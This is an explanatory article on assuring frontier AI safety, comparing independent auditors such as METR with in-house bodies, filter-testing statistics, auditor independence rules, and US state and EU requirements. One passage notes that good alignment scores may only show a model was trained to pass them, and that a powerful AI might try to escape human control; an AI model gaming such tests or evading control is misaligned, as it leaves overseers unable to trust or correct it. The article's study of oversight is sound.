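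The evaluators can now report that the filters stopped all 300 of their attempts. If the real success rate for such attempts were 1%, all 300 would fail only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 1%. They can also report that Larkfield has a written release procedure and that its documents don't obviously contradict it.

The evaluators can't establish that the model is safe to release. An attacker with a success rate of 0.5% who tried 1,000 times would have about a 99% chance of getting through at least once, and a more skilled attacker might have a higher success rate. The evaluators have to take Larkfield's word that the filters they tested are the ones customers will get. They also don't know whether staff are using a stronger model with no filters.

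They may not learn about the March release, when the chief executive overruled the safety group. Larkfield could truthfully tell them that the group reviews every release. An AAL-2 audit should uncover the override, because the auditors would read the release records and ask people in several departments how decisions are really made. They would also repeat some of Larkfield's tests and confirm that the audited model was the one on sale. But the audit could take months and could still miss a hidden project or a careful deception.

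The independence rules are stricter than anything frontier developers now apply to themselves:

- Lead auditors own no direct stake in the company, and people who move between auditors and developers wait out a cooling-off period.
- Audit firms avoid relying heavily on one client and keep auditing apart from consulting. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as too much from one client, though the limit may have to be higher in such a small field.
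- Payment never depends on the result. From AAL-3 upwards, it can't come from the company under audit.
- Standard contract terms make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor, and an oversight body can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
- If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors count this against it.

Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal audit function independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. This is stricter than IEC's note on in-house assessors. The proposal calls for progress on new ways to pay auditors by the end of 2026. Anthropic has so far paid Accenture directly, but agrees this isn't ideal.

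### What the law requires

Three U.S. states have passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Neither requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

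The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and many frontier developers have signed it.

| Rule | Outside assessment | What the company may do itself |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The company has to disclose how it uses outside assessors | Assess its models, write its framework and oversee compliance |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No required audit | Much the same |
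| SB 315 (Illinois) | An independent audit every year from 2028 | Write its framework and decide on releases |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators test models, with exceptions | Give its board assurance about how it manages risk |

The Code's exceptions cover models that are about as safe as one already assessed, and cases where a developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Its eighth commitment requires someone to be responsible for assuring the board that the company's risk management is adequate. As Gomez and colleagues point out, the Code doesn't specify whether that person is an employee or an outsider, so a company can meet this requirement with an internal auditor.

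If the Illinois auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the audits will resemble the yearly review Anthropic already commissions, and a developer with loose thresholds could pass easily. The audits would be more useful if the auditors could also judge whether the thresholds make sense.

A government's findings about a model can have legal force in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

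According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Amodei has called for US law to go further, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency, similar to the aviation regulator, that can block or withdraw dangerous models. Anthropic supported all three state laws, but Amodei now argues that transparency is no longer enough. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's registration statement, the company will bring in embedded evaluators whatever its competitors do, but will adopt the rest of Amodei's plan to slow the industry down only if the whole industry does.

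### Can in-house bodies do the same job?

In-house bodies are best placed to act quickly. When OpenAI's staff finally recognised what was happening on 20 July, they could block the hacking tests themselves. METR's staff at Anthropic could have seen similar evidence, but they would have had to persuade someone with the authority to stop the work. In-house bodies can also influence a decision before it is made. The RSO took part in designing Anthropic's filters, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has twice formally asked for a delay.

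Outsiders also tend to be slow. METR published its judgement on Anthropic's 15 July models 113 days later, about as long as developers typically take to release another major model. Embedded evaluators should be faster, since they don't have to wait for a finished report. But even a fast evaluator would have no power to stop anything, and a developer would be reluctant to give that power to an organisation that loses nothing from a delay.

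In-house staff can act quickly and with authority, but that helps only if they do so. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking tests continue. An outsider less used to such tests might have been more alarmed.

Outside assessors have less to lose personally from an unwelcome finding. An Anthropic employee who argues that a model has crossed a threshold may be delaying a colleague's launch and reducing the value of her own shares. A METR evaluator who reaches the same conclusion might lose access to Anthropic, but should keep his job. Outsiders can also question the criteria, by publicly arguing that a threshold is in the wrong place, while a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group applies the company's framework. Regulators and customers have more reason to believe a favourable assessment from outsiders, who have less to gain from it.

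Some people object that outsiders lack the expertise and computing power to assess frontier models properly. Developers employ many of the leading specialists and own most of the hardware, so evaluators depend on them for both.

Many people on both sides think that in-house and outside assessment do different jobs. Gomez and colleagues see internal audit as a complement to outside evaluation, and Anthropic writes that embedded evaluators don't reduce its own accountability. In functional safety, too, an assessor gives a recommendation and someone inside the company decides. On this view, METR and the RSO couldn't replace each other, because somebody at Anthropic has to decide whether to release a model, and an officer who approved a release can't give the public an independent opinion of it.

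This seems right, but it doesn't mean a company can do one job well and skip the other. California's law lets a developer rely almost entirely on in-house checks, and one that does so is effectively using them as a substitute for independent assessment, whatever it calls them.

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it may be too early to talk about auditing at all. Her *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that developers rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Without a reliable method, an independent assessor is offering a judgement, as an insider would be.

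Her answer is to publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can test it and standards can develop. That would help both kinds of assessor, but in November Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Some of that secrecy is probably justified, but the more evidence has to stay secret, the more important it is that someone other than the developer has seen it.
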